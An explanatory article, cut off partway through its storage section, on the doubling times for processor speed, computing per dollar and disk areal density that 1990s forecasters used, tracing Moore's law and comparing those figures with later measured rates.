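# Doubling times for computer speed and storage density in 1990s technology forecasts

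## What is a doubling time, and where did the common figures come from?

In the 1990s, a number of engineers, computer scientists and philosophers forecast how fast computers would run, and how much they would store, ten, thirty or fifty years later. Most started with a current machine, assumed that speed or capacity would double at a fixed interval (the doubling time), and counted doublings up to a chosen year or level of performance, such as an estimate of what the human brain can do. Some forecasters set the doubling time at about two years, while many measurements from that decade pointed to eighteen months or even twelve.

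A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2.8 in three years, while one that doubles every eighteen months grows by a factor of 4. Over fifty years, the two results differ by a factor of about 300. Writers of the time used "Moore's law", named after Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip maker Intel, for doubling times of one year, eighteen months and two years. Moore himself published only the one-year and two-year figures, and they were for the number of components on a chip, not the speed of a computer.

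### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. If it stands at Q₀ today and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)

Statisticians more often quote the annual growth rate g, written as a fraction, so that 41% is 0.41. After T years of such growth the quantity has doubled, which means that (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms gives the conversion in both directions:

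T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)  and  g = 2^(1/T) − 1

At 41% a year, for example, T is 0.693 divided by 0.344, or almost exactly two years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Factor gained in 10 years | Factor gained in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3.0 years | 10 | 104,000 |
| 41% | 2.0 years | 31 | 29 million |
| 60% | 1.5 years | 110 | 16 billion |
| 100% | 1.0 year | 1,024 | 1.1 million billion |

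The last column is sensitive to rounding. An exact eighteen-month doubling is 58.7% a year, and using that instead of the rounded 60% lowers the fifty-year factor from 16 billion to about 11 billion. The time a given gain takes is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. A thousandfold gain is very nearly ten doublings, so it takes ten, fifteen or twenty years at the three common rates.

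A growth percentage can be either a continuous rate or an annual increase, and writers do not always say which. Fitting a curve of the form e^(rt) to data gives a continuous rate r, for which the doubling time is ln 2 / r. A continuous rate of 32% a year means doubling in 26 months, while annual growth of 32% means doubling in 30 months.

### The quantities that forecasts ran together

A chip, or integrated circuit, is an electronic circuit built in one piece on a sliver of silicon. Its components are mostly transistors, which act as switches. The number of components on a chip is their density multiplied by the chip's area, so it can rise without any increase in density if the chip is larger.

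Clock rate is the number of cycles a processor runs each second, in megahertz or gigahertz. Processors can do different amounts of work in each cycle, so speed is measured separately, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), in operations per second for large machines, or by the time a computer needs to run a standard program. Intel's 486 processor doubled in speed in two years with no increase in its number of transistors. The first model ran at 20 MIPS in 1989, and later versions reached 27 MIPS in 1990 and 41 in 1991. The speed of a whole computer depends on more than its processor, since a fast chip may have to wait for memory.

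Price-performance is speed or storage per dollar, so it depends on the market as well as the engineering. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, a September 1997 interview, Moore said that the price of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the chips used for a computer's main memory) had fallen 80% in a year because manufacturers could make more than buyers wanted. A dollar bought five times as much memory, which is more than two doublings, but Moore noted that manufacturers were not making five times as many chips.

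For disks, the basic quantity is areal density, the number of bits per unit of disk surface, usually a square inch. A drive's capacity depends on areal density and on the diameter and number of its disks. Price per byte is the drive's price divided by its capacity, and because it falls, its rate of change is given as a halving time. These quantities don't measure how quickly a drive finds and delivers data. That speed depends on a spinning disk and a moving arm, and the Computer History Museum's *2015* notes that it improved far more slowly than the other measures.

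All of these can plot as straight lines on logarithmic paper, and the lines can have quite different slopes.

### One year, then two

The common figures go back to *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which Moore wrote while he was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chip maker. He argued that a packaged piece of silicon costs about the same whatever it holds, so each added component lowers the average cost per component. But each addition also raises the chance that a defect spoils the chip, and past a certain point the falling yield (the share of chips that work) pushes the cost per component up again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip, and Moore reckoned that this number had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason why that rate should not hold for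 at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 in 1975.

Moore had little evidence for his forecast. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points, for circuits dating from 1959 to 1964, and the newest was a product that Fairchild had not yet released. The round numbers in Moore's article also don't all fit one curve. Growth from 50 components to 65,000 in ten years means doubling in slightly under twelve months, but Moore also expected about 1,000 components in 1970, which means doubling in fourteen. He told Scientific American that precision had not mattered to his argument, which was that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. The article mentions that smaller structures can run faster for the same power per unit of area, but it gives no rate of improvement for speed.

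Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, returned to the curve in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). This paper counts the components in the most complex circuits on the market, whereas the 1965 article had dealt with the cheapest size. Annual doubling since the first planar transistor of 1959 (the flat design from which integrated circuits grew) had increased the count by a factor of about 65,000. Moore split this increase into three factors, and the doubling times below are calculated from them using the formula above.

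| Source of the gain, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doubling time on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines and spacings | 32 | 3.2 years |
| "Device and circuit cleverness" | about 100 | 2.4 years |
| All together | about 65,000 | 1.0 year |

Cleverness meant wasting less of the chip's surface, by giving less room to isolation and wiring and by shrinking components towards the smallest size the process allowed. It had contributed more than either chip area or line width. The 1975 point on Moore's graph was a charge-coupled device, a kind of memory that passes electric charge from one electrode to the next and needs no contacts inside the array. Such a chip had little empty space left to remove, and Moore expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. He expected chip area and line width to continue on their existing trends. Growth would therefore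 slow, and by the end of the decade it "might approximate a doubling every two years".

Unlike the one-year figure, the two-year figure began as an engineering estimate with a stated reason, though it was rounded. If cleverness contributes nothing, the remaining factor of 640 over sixteen years gives a doubling time of about 21 months. Moore's breakdown would have supported a figure between eighteen months and two years nearly as well.

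Charge-coupled memories failed commercially because natural background radiation caused errors in them, and the slowdown Moore had expected after five years came almost at once. By the late 1970s components per chip were doubling about every two years, as he had predicted, but chips had fewer components than he had forecast.

Most later readers missed that the graph has no points for 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that he was plotting the most complex chips that could be made, and he left those years out because he could find hardly any products from them that came near that limit. Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph in 1977 in *Science* and *Scientific American*. In *Science* he labelled it as circuit complexity against time, so a reader could easily take it for a record of chips in general. Noyce also popularized the phrase "Moore's law", though Moore credited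 Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, with coining it.

### Where eighteen months came from

The eighteen-month figure is usually credited to David House, an Intel executive, who was describing chip performance. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years and smaller transistors also switch faster, performance should grow faster than the component count.

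The sum works out well with numbers that Moore gave much later. In *Keynote Transcript*, a talk to Intel's developer forum, Moore (1997) said that the smallest feature on a chip halves in size about every six years. If a transistor of half the size switches twice as fast, then switching speed doubles every 72 months, while component count doubles every 24. Rates of doubling add, and 1/72 + 1/24 = 1/18, so performance doubles every 18 months. This is a reconstruction and may not match House's own working. It also assumes that a processor with twice the components does twice the work in each cycle, and that designers can keep raising the clock rate without the chip overheating, which became a real obstacle in the 2000s.

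House's remark is poorly documented. Some accounts place it in 1975 and others later, and writers who used the eighteen-month figure in the 1990s could not say where it had come from. The figure was still widely attributed to Moore. As late as the mid-2000s, eWeek's *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing* said that the idea he published in 1965 was a doubling of processing power every eighteen months. His 1965 article actually gave an interval of one year and counted components. Moore had tried to correct the record in 1997, when he told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months," and added that the industry's doubling time was then roughly two years.

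Memory chips give the same eighteen-month doubling time, independently of processors. Each generation of DRAM had four times the capacity of the last: 1 megabit, then 4, 16 and 64. Quadrupling is two doublings, so if a generation took three years, capacity per chip doubled every eighteen months. If it took two years, as it sometimes did, capacity doubled every twelve. By the early 1980s, some people in the industry thought Moore's law applied only to DRAM, because DRAM chips were the most complex on sale and their repeating cells made them easy to compare.

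But capacity per chip grew faster than the underlying technology improved. Moore described a new manufacturing generation about every three years, with each one cutting the smallest feature to 0.7 of its former size. That halves the area of a component, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, and gives one doubling in three years, or 26% a year. Capacity per chip doubled twice in that time, so the other doubling had to come from larger chips and tighter cell designs. Across 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months, though the fitted curve leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. This is compatible with capacity per chip doubling every eighteen months if chip area doubled about every five years.

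Someone who wrote "eighteen months" in 1995 might have been repeating House's figure for performance or the industry's usual figure for memory chips, and would seldom have said which. Because the two figures matched, eighteen months probably seemed better established than it was.

### A target for the industry

By then the industry was also using the figure as a target. Moore said in the 1997 interview that his law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and spent what it took. He thought it had helped the Japanese manufacturers most. Once they saw that memory went up by a factor of four each time, they knew what to aim at and when.

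The 64-kilobit memory chip, around 1980, shows how firms could lose heavily by falling behind the curve, and nearly as heavily by trying to jump ahead of it. American firms tried to get ahead by building in techniques needed for the next generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms enlarged their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Since the cost of a memory chip fell steeply as output rose, the early firms had already driven prices down by the time the late ones began selling. Before this competition, a delay at a few American companies could hold up a whole generation of chips, but now their customers went to a rival. By 1983 Japanese firms held three quarters of the world DRAM market.

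Sources disagree about how far Moore intended any of this. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that he designed it to push his own engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. It also argues that he and his associates promoted the law across the industry because Intel could not keep to the curve unless other companies developed the materials and machines. Looking back, Moore doubted that anybody had planned a business around his 1975 figures or paid them much attention. The 1965 article reads in part as a sales pitch, and Moore called it one, which gives some support to the claim that he meant the law to sell chips. It is harder to show that any engineers worked to the curve in the early years.

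The semiconductor industry's road map, as Moore described it in his keynote, called for features to shrink by a factor of 0.7 every three years. This target gives forecasters some reason to expect chip density to keep pace for as long as companies can pay for the research and the physics allows it. Because the target covers only line widths, it gives them much less reason to expect any particular rate of change in computer speed or disk prices.

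### The law as forecasters found it in 1997

The confusion peaked in the autumn of 1997. The host who introduced Moore's keynote on 30 September joked that Moore had settled on eighteen months after catching eighteen fish on a trip in 1965. Moore then showed charts that give several different answers under the formula above. Density from finer features alone doubled every three years. The performance of Intel's processors had risen about 20,000-fold since the company's first, the 4004, in 1971, which is a doubling every 22 months. The average price of a transistor had fallen by almost six orders of magnitude in thirty years, halving about every eighteen months. All three figures describe the same industry over much the same period, and a listener could have taken any of them for "Moore's law".

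A few months later the philosopher Nick Bostrom needed a growth rate for computing power to estimate when machines might match the human brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first written in 1997, Bostrom (1998) introduces Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. He adds that the interval used to be two years and that the newest data suggested twelve months. In a note he concedes that "it is not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says", because the interval could be one year, two years, or whatever the latest measurements give, and because Moore had written about circuit density but everybody now used his name for speed. He therefore restates the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

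Any two quantities that grow steadily are highly correlated, whatever their rates. If one doubles every eighteen months and another every two years, they will be almost perfectly correlated on a logarithmic scale over thirty years, even though the first will have grown by 32 times as large a factor as the second. The high correlation between density and speed therefore does not support his view that the difference between them had not mattered much so far.

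The restatement is a sensible definition, but it separates the law from its evidence. Moore's graphs of 1965 and 1975 count components and are not based on data about speed per dollar. Bostrom also departed from his new definition when he turned to the brain. He started with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 trillion operations a second, and doubled its speed every twelve or eighteen months without holding the budget fixed. A supercomputer can get faster because its chips improve or because a government buys more of them, but only the first affects computing power per dollar.

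## How fast did processor speed improve?

In the 1980s and 1990s, computer speed grew somewhat faster than the number of components on a chip. The speed of a single microprocessor doubled about every twenty months from the mid-1980s to 2003. Computing per dollar and the speed of the largest machines doubled even faster, every eleven to sixteen months. After that, single processors improved much more slowly, mainly because engineers could no longer raise clock rates without overheating the chip. Much of the growth since 2003 has come from running many processors at once.

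### Measured rates in the 1980s and 1990s

On the usual record, microprocessor speed grew by 25 to 35% a year before the mid-1980s (estimates differ) and then by about 52% a year until 2003, a rate that doubles speed every twenty months. The record rates processors by how quickly they run a set of test programs, relative to the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of 1978. Most of the programs come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose set for 2000 included a C compiler, a chess program and a file compressor. SPEC replaces the set every few years, so a long series has to link old scores to new ones through machines that ran both sets.

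A SPEC score, which doesn't account for price, depends on the processor, its memory and the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Better compilers can raise scores on unchanged hardware, and they raised the score on one program in the 2006 set 18-fold. Microprocessor Report (1995), a trade newsletter, separated hardware gains from compiler gains for x86 processors, the Intel line inside most PCs. Hardware speed had risen about 40% a year from the 8088 to the 486 and 50% a year since then, and compilers added another 5 to 10% a year. With compilers included, x86 speed was therefore doubling about every eighteen months in the mid-1990s.

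The estimated doubling time depends as much on the starting machine as on the test. In January 1994 the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's printed *CPU Performance*, which compares the 6502 processor of 1975, used in the Apple II, with Intel's Pentium of 1993. The Pentium was 1,290 times as fast, so speed had doubled every 1.70 years, compared with the "commonly accepted" two years. But a fast workstation of 1993 was 110.9 times as fast as the VAX of 1978, which gives a doubling time of 2.2 years. The VAX was a much larger machine than the Apple II and already twenty times as fast, which left less room for improvement.

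Computing per dollar grew faster than speed alone. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected price and performance data for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the PCs of 2006. He estimated how many standard computations each could do per second and their inflation-adjusted cost, including interest, depreciation and running costs. The cost of a computation fell at a continuous rate of 74.3% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 60.8% a year from 1995 to 2006. The amount of computing a dollar could buy therefore doubled every eleven months in the first period and every fourteen months in the second.

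The slowdown after 1995 is within the margin of error. The decade before 1985 was unusually slow, with a doubling time of 3.2 years, and the average doubling time from 1975 to 1995 was about seventeen months. The typical machine also became cheaper. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, its speed rose at a continuous rate of 54% a year while the cost per computation fell at 74%, so roughly a quarter of the fall in cost per computation came from lower machine prices.

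Nordhaus also tested how much the choice of benchmark affects the result. For the same 30 PCs, sold over eleven months in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar improved at 38% a year when measured with one set of office programs and 24% with another. These rates give doubling times of 1.8 and 2.9 years, and he could not find out why they differed. The gap was smaller from 1992 to 2002, when performance per dollar improved at 62% a year on his own measure and 52% on a standard PC benchmark, giving doubling times of thirteen and sixteen months.

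Official price indexes fell much more slowly. The US government's index for personal computers fell at a rate of 28.6% a year between 1990 and 2004, halving every 2.4 years. One reason is that most of a PC's price is for things other than the processor. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a $218 Pentium 4. Disks, ports, software and the case did not get cheaper nearly as fast as processors.

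*Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (Butler, Mount and Hildreth, 2013) plots the processing power that particle physicists bought per million dollars over three decades. The purchases were for L3, an experiment at the European laboratory CERN; BaBar, at the SLAC laboratory in California; and parts of the programme at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A line that doubles every 1.3 years fits the data well. Over thirty years, that rate gives a nine-million-fold gain, compared with 33,000-fold for a doubling every two years. Butler and colleagues call their chart "highly selective" because it covers only a few experiments. The data also reflect any move to a cheaper kind of machine, which may partly explain why the growth is faster than in the SPEC series.

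*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) describes the TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's 500 largest supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. The top machine's speed rose from 59.7 billion floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) per second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006. Nordhaus put this growth at 87% a year, a doubling every thirteen months, but he suspected that builders had tuned their machines to the test. The speed of the slowest machine on the list grew 90% a year from 1994 to 2008, according to the supercomputing news site HPCwire (2015), so the growth was not confined to a few prestige projects. The list's total performance grew faster than Moore's law because builders also put more chips into each machine,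 as Feldman notes in *TOP500 Meanderings* (2017).

| Measure | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One microprocessor, SPEC programs | mid-1980s to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| x86 processors with compiler gains (Microprocessor Report) | 1989–1995 | 55–60% | 1.5–1.6 years |
| Computing per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| Computing per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |
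| Processing power bought for physics (Butler and colleagues) | three decades to 2013 | 70% | 1.3 years |
| Fastest supercomputer (Nordhaus) | 1993–2006 | 87% | 1.1 years |

Every doubling time in the table is shorter than two years. The longest is for one chip running ordinary programs, the measure closest to "processor speed" in the narrow sense.

### Why speed outran the component count

A processor's speed is its clock rate multiplied by the work it does in each cycle. Both rose at once, and the chips of the period show by how much. Motorola's 68000, a common processor of the 1980s, ran at 12.5 MHz and was about as fast as the VAX. The Pentium of 1993 ran at 66 MHz and was 64.5 times as fast as the VAX. Its clock was 5.3 times faster, and it did 12.2 times as much work per cycle:

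5.3 × 12.2 ≈ 64.5

A processor with a higher clock rate can also do less work per cycle. The 200 MHz Alpha processor from Digital Equipment Corporation, the maker of the VAX, had three times the Pentium's clock rate but did 57% as much work per cycle, so it was 1.7 times as fast.

Clock rates rose partly because smaller transistors switch faster. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its operating voltage by the same factor. The effect is now called Dennard scaling. With the usual factor of 0.7 per generation:

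- The transistor takes up half its former area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
- Its capacitance, which fixes how much charge it must move at a given voltage, falls to 0.7.
- It switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.
- The power it uses is capacitance × voltage² × frequency, or 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, which is about half of what it was.

Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Designers could therefore double the number of transistors and raise the clock rate by 40% without making the chip hotter.

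But actual clock rates rose far more than this. A PC processor ran at about 25 MHz in 1985 and 3 GHz in 2002, a doubling every two and a half years. From Intel's 386 to the Pentium 4, the smallest features shrank 16-fold while the clock rate rose 200-fold. Faster transistors account for a factor of roughly 16, and the remaining factor of 12 or so came from design. The main technique was pipelining, which splits each instruction into stages so that the processor can work on several instructions at once, as on an assembly line. Each stage does less work, so the clock can run faster. The 386 had two stages and late versions of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty. Without these design improvements, processors in the early 2010s would have run at only about 500 MHz.

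Designers used the growing number of transistors to do more work per clock cycle. They added caches (small, fast memories on the chip that reduce how often the processor must use main memory), circuits that start several instructions at once, and circuits that guess which instructions will come next and begin them early. By 2001 the fastest microprocessors were about 15 times as fast as better manufacturing alone would have made them.

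But extra transistors brought diminishing returns. Under Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, performance rises only as the square root of a design's complexity, so doubling the transistors gives about 1.4 times the work per cycle. The derivation of the eighteen-month figure in the previous section assumed instead that doubling the components would double the work. If components double every 24 months, Pollack's rule gives a doubling of work per cycle every 48 months. The clock rate doubled about every 29.5 months between 1985 and 2002. Adding the two rates gives 1/48 + 1/29.5 ≈ 1/18.3, so speed should have doubled about every eighteen months. The simpler derivation reached nearly the same answer because its overestimate of the gain from components roughly offset its underestimate of the gain from clock rate.

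This calculation is rough, because pipelines also use transistors and the SPEC record gives a doubling time of twenty months rather than eighteen, but it shows how much of the fast growth depended on clock rate. If clock rates stopped rising, a designer who used every new transistor to make a single processor faster could expect its speed to double only every four years.

### The end of faster clocks

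Manufacturers never followed Dennard's scaling rules exactly. They kept processors at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, since 5 volts was the standard supply and heat was not yet a problem. They then lowered the voltage, but more slowly than they shrank the features. The higher voltage made transistors faster but also produced more heat, and power per unit of chip area rose more than 32-fold between the release of the 386 and 2005.

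By about 2005, chip designers could not cut the supply voltage much further. A transistor switches on only above a certain voltage, called its threshold. Designers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too if they want to keep the speed, and a transistor with a low threshold leaks current even when it is off. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, the power per transistor changes by a factor of 0.7 (capacitance) × 1 (voltage squared) × 1.43 (clock speed), which leaves it almost exactly the same. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so a chip that also took the 40% faster clock would produce twice as much heat per square millimetre as the previous generation.

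In 2004 Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, because of this problem. Clock rates had already levelled off, and since 2005 the fastest have stayed between about 4 and 6 GHz. If the trend of 1985 to 2002 had continued, processors would have reached about 270 GHz by 2018. Transistors kept getting faster for some years, but designers used the gain to shorten the pipeline and do more work in each stage, which takes less energy.

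Improvement in energy efficiency slowed as well. From the 1950s, the number of computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years, a trend called Koomey's law after Jonathan Koomey, who documented it in 2010. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time since 2000 had been about 2.6 years, which reduces the gain over a decade from 83-fold to 14-fold. Some products improved faster. After setting a public target, AMD made its laptop processors 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. Leading AI chips have doubled their efficiency about every two years, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*.

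Before power became a limit, forecasters could treat efficiency as secondary. Since then, computer speed at a fixed power supply has grown only as fast as efficiency, because speed is the number of operations per joule multiplied by the joules available each second. Any faster growth requires more power, which increases the electricity bill.

### Many cores and graphics processors

After clock rates stalled, manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. A typical PC chip of 2018 had six cores running at 4 GHz. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

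Ordinary programs therefore gained much less than before. Microprocessor speed on the SPEC programs had been growing 52% a year, but it grew 23% a year between 2003 and 2011, 12% between 2011 and 2015, and 4% between 2015 and 2018. At 4% a year, speed takes almost eighteen years to double. Growth in speed per dollar also fell, from 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 to 8% between 2008 and 2013. Butler and colleagues wrote in 2013 that their data on the physicists' purchases did not rule out a marked slowdown from about 2010.

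The slowdown made specialized chips more attractive. When general-purpose processors were improving by 48% a year per dollar, they soon caught up with a chip designed for one task. Under one set of assumptions about design costs, a chip 100 times as fast at its task needed sales of about 83,000 to pay off at that rate, but only about 15,000 once general-purpose processors were improving by 8% a year. Graphics processors (GPUs) were already available in large numbers. They have many simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits both computer graphics and the training of neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence.

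GPUs improved more slowly than processors did in the 1990s. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, from the research institute Epoch AI, examined 470 models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that floating-point operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that the difference came from laboratories buying better GPUs over time, and concluded that two years was too short an estimate of the doubling time for the underlying hardware.

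More recent figures for AI chips are higher. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by inflation-adjusted spending on them. It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement. Performance per dollar grew at a fitted rate of 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, has the same figure.

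The fit covers only twelve quarters, and progress was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the market leader, Nvidia. Using only the first and last quarters gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. The figures also use the peak speeds on makers' data sheets, which real programs seldom reach, and they value Google's and Amazon's own chips at close to what those companies pay to have them made. However, a longer comparison supports the faster estimate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

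Individual chips have sped up more slowly at a fixed precision. Epoch AI finds that the speed of machine-learning chips in 16-bit operations has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. The combined computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown much faster, doubling every nine months. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, higher spending accounts for more than half of that growth.

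Supercomputers have combined all of these methods. The Chinese machine LineShine leads the June list in TOP500 (2026), at 2.198 billion billion operations a second. Its 13,789,440 cores, 304 to a chip, run at 1.55 GHz, about half the clock rate of a good PC processor in 2002. LineShine is about 7,800 times as fast as the November 2006 leader, IBM's Blue Gene/L, which had 131,072 processors. It has 105 times as many cores, and each is about 74 times as fast, so the two factors contribute almost equally to the gain. Since the clock is slow, most of a core's speed must come from parallel arithmetic inside it. On the list's test, each core completes about 100 operations per cycle.

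The speed of the fastest machine on the list doubled every eighteen months between 2006 and 2026, compared with every thirteen months between 1993 and 2006. Growth in the speed of the slowest machine also fell, from 90% a year to 55% after 2008, HPCwire reported. Much of the remaining growth depends on building larger machines. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, according to TOP500, and doubling its speed by adding cores of the same kind would take about twice as much power.

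### Average doubling times since the mid-1990s

The averages below start around when the 1990s forecasts were written. The two microprocessor rows compound the growth rates given above for successive periods. The computing-per-dollar row compounds Nordhaus's rate for 1995 to 2006, Epoch AI's rate for GPUs from 2006 to 2021, and Epoch AI's rate for AI chips from then on.

| Measure | Period | Total gain | Average doubling time |
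|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer | 1993–2026 | 37 million | 1.3 years |
| Computing per dollar, best-suited hardware | 1995–2026 | about 400,000 | 1.7 years |
| Microprocessor speed per dollar | 1994–2013 | about 200 | 2.5 years |
| Microprocessor speed, SPEC programs | 1994–2018 | about 400 | 2.8 years |

The supercomputer figure is the most certain because it needs only two measurements on the same test. The computing-per-dollar figure is much less certain. Its data switch from whole computers to bare chips and from mixed programs to peak arithmetic, and it assumes that the AI-chip rate measured from 2023 already applied in 2021. If GPUs had instead kept their older doubling time of 2.46 years until 2026, the average doubling time would be about 1.75 years.

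For a program that can use only one core, the result is worse than the table shows. If growth has stayed at 4% a year since 2018, the average doubling time from 1994 to 2026 is about 3.5 years. A forecaster in 1994 who assumed a two-year doubling time would have expected processors to be 65,000 times as fast by 2026, but they would be only about 550 times as fast on the SPEC programs. For the fastest supercomputer of 2026, the same assumption would have given a speed that was too low by a factor of more than 100.

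## How fast did storage density improve?

The areal density of disk drives doubled every two years on average from the first drive in 1956 to the mid-2010s. It doubled about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, every eighteen months in the early 1990s and nearly every year around 2000. Since about 2011 a doubling has taken seven to ten years, so the average doubling time from 1997 to 2026 is nearly three years.

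### How a disk stores bits

A disk drive stores data on one or more spinning platters with a thin magnetic coating. A head on a moving arm writes data by magnetizing short stretches of the coating along circular tracks, and a sensor in the head reads the data back by detecting the magnetic fields of those stretches. Areal density is the number of bits per inch of track multiplied by the number of tracks per inch. StorageNewsletter's *History (1998): IBM Promises 10 Billion Bits Per Square Inch on HDD* reports that an IBM laboratory disk had 315,000 bits per inch and 36,800 tracks per inch, or 11.6 billion bits per square inch.

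Most of the gain in density has come from shrinking everything. In *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (IBM, 2000), Thompson and Best explain that if engineers halve every dimension of the head and the coating, including the gap between them, the magnetic fields keep their shape and strength. Twice as many bits then fit along each inch of track, and twice as many tracks fit side by side, so density rises fourfold.

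The disk's coating consists of tiny grains that each act as a permanent magnet, and in drives of that time one bit covered a few hundred of them. The grains lie at random across the edges of the bit, which makes the signal noisy, and the noise gets worse if a bit has fewer grains. Engineers therefore shrink the grains along with the bits. Halving a grain's dimensions cuts both its volume and the energy that holds its magnetization in place to an eighth. Much below a diameter of ten nanometres, ordinary heat can flip a grain's magnetization, and the disk loses its data. Engineers call this the superparamagnetic limit.

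Thompson and Best expected simple shrinking to reach its limit at about 40 billion bits per square inch. They thought that coatings that hold their magnetization more strongly, squarer bits and better error correction could raise density to between 100 and 200 billion. Earlier engineers had put the limit at 2 million, 7 million and 130 million, and by 2000 the best drives stored nearly a hundred times as many bits per square inch as the highest of these estimates.

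### From the first disk to a billion bits

IBM's RAMAC, the first disk drive, recorded 100 bits per inch of track. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), a chapter projecting computing fifty years ahead, Microsoft researchers Gordon Bell and Jim Gray put the tracks a tenth of an inch apart, which gives a density of 1,000 bits per square inch. The Computer History Museum's *2014* gives 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch. The difference is one doubling, which has little effect on an average over forty years or more.

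By 1971, IBM's 3330 drive held 780,000 bits per square inch. Density had grown 50% a year from the museum's starting point, doubling every 1.7 years. For the next twenty years it grew only about 25% a year, doubling every 3.1 years, as the technology matured. It then grew 60% a year, doubling every eighteen months.

Papers by IBM engineers support the last two rates. Thompson and Best date the 60% growth from 1991, and *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003) marks both rates on a chart of IBM's products. The rates also roughly agree with the recorded densities. Starting from 780,000 bits in 1971, growth of 25% a year for twenty years and then 60% a year for five gives about 710 million in 1996. Bell and Gray report that IBM shipped a drive with a billion that year.

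By early 1990, IBM had stored a billion bits on a square inch in the laboratory. Bell and Gray calculated a growth rate of over 50% a year from the millionfold increase in the 33 years up to that result, but they were comparing a product with a laboratory experiment. Between products, the same increase took 39 years, which lowers the rate to about 42% a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 years to 2.0.

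Before 1991, disk heads read by induction. A magnetized stretch of track produced a voltage in the head as it passed. This signal gets weaker as the bits shrink. In 1991 IBM introduced magnetoresistive heads, which pass a constant current through a film of nickel and iron. The field of a passing bit turns the film's magnetization, which changes the film's electrical resistance, and the head detects this change as a voltage. The signal's strength does not depend on how fast the disk moves, which suited drives with small platters.

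Thompson and Best attribute the faster growth partly to better heads. They also credit new independent suppliers of heads, disks and electronics, which increased competition, and the industry's move to small drives, which engineers could redesign more quickly. They suspect that IBM raised the rate by choosing to compete through technology, so 60% "may be higher than should be expected in a normal competitive market".

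### Near-yearly doubling around 2000

The signal from a magnetoresistive head drops off at around 5 billion bits per square inch. Its successor, the giant-magnetoresistive head, reached the market in 1997. It has two magnetic films with a very thin conducting layer between them. One film's magnetization is fixed, and a passing bit can turn the other's. Electrons collide more often when the two magnetizations are not parallel, which raises the resistance. The signal is nearly twice as strong as in the older head.

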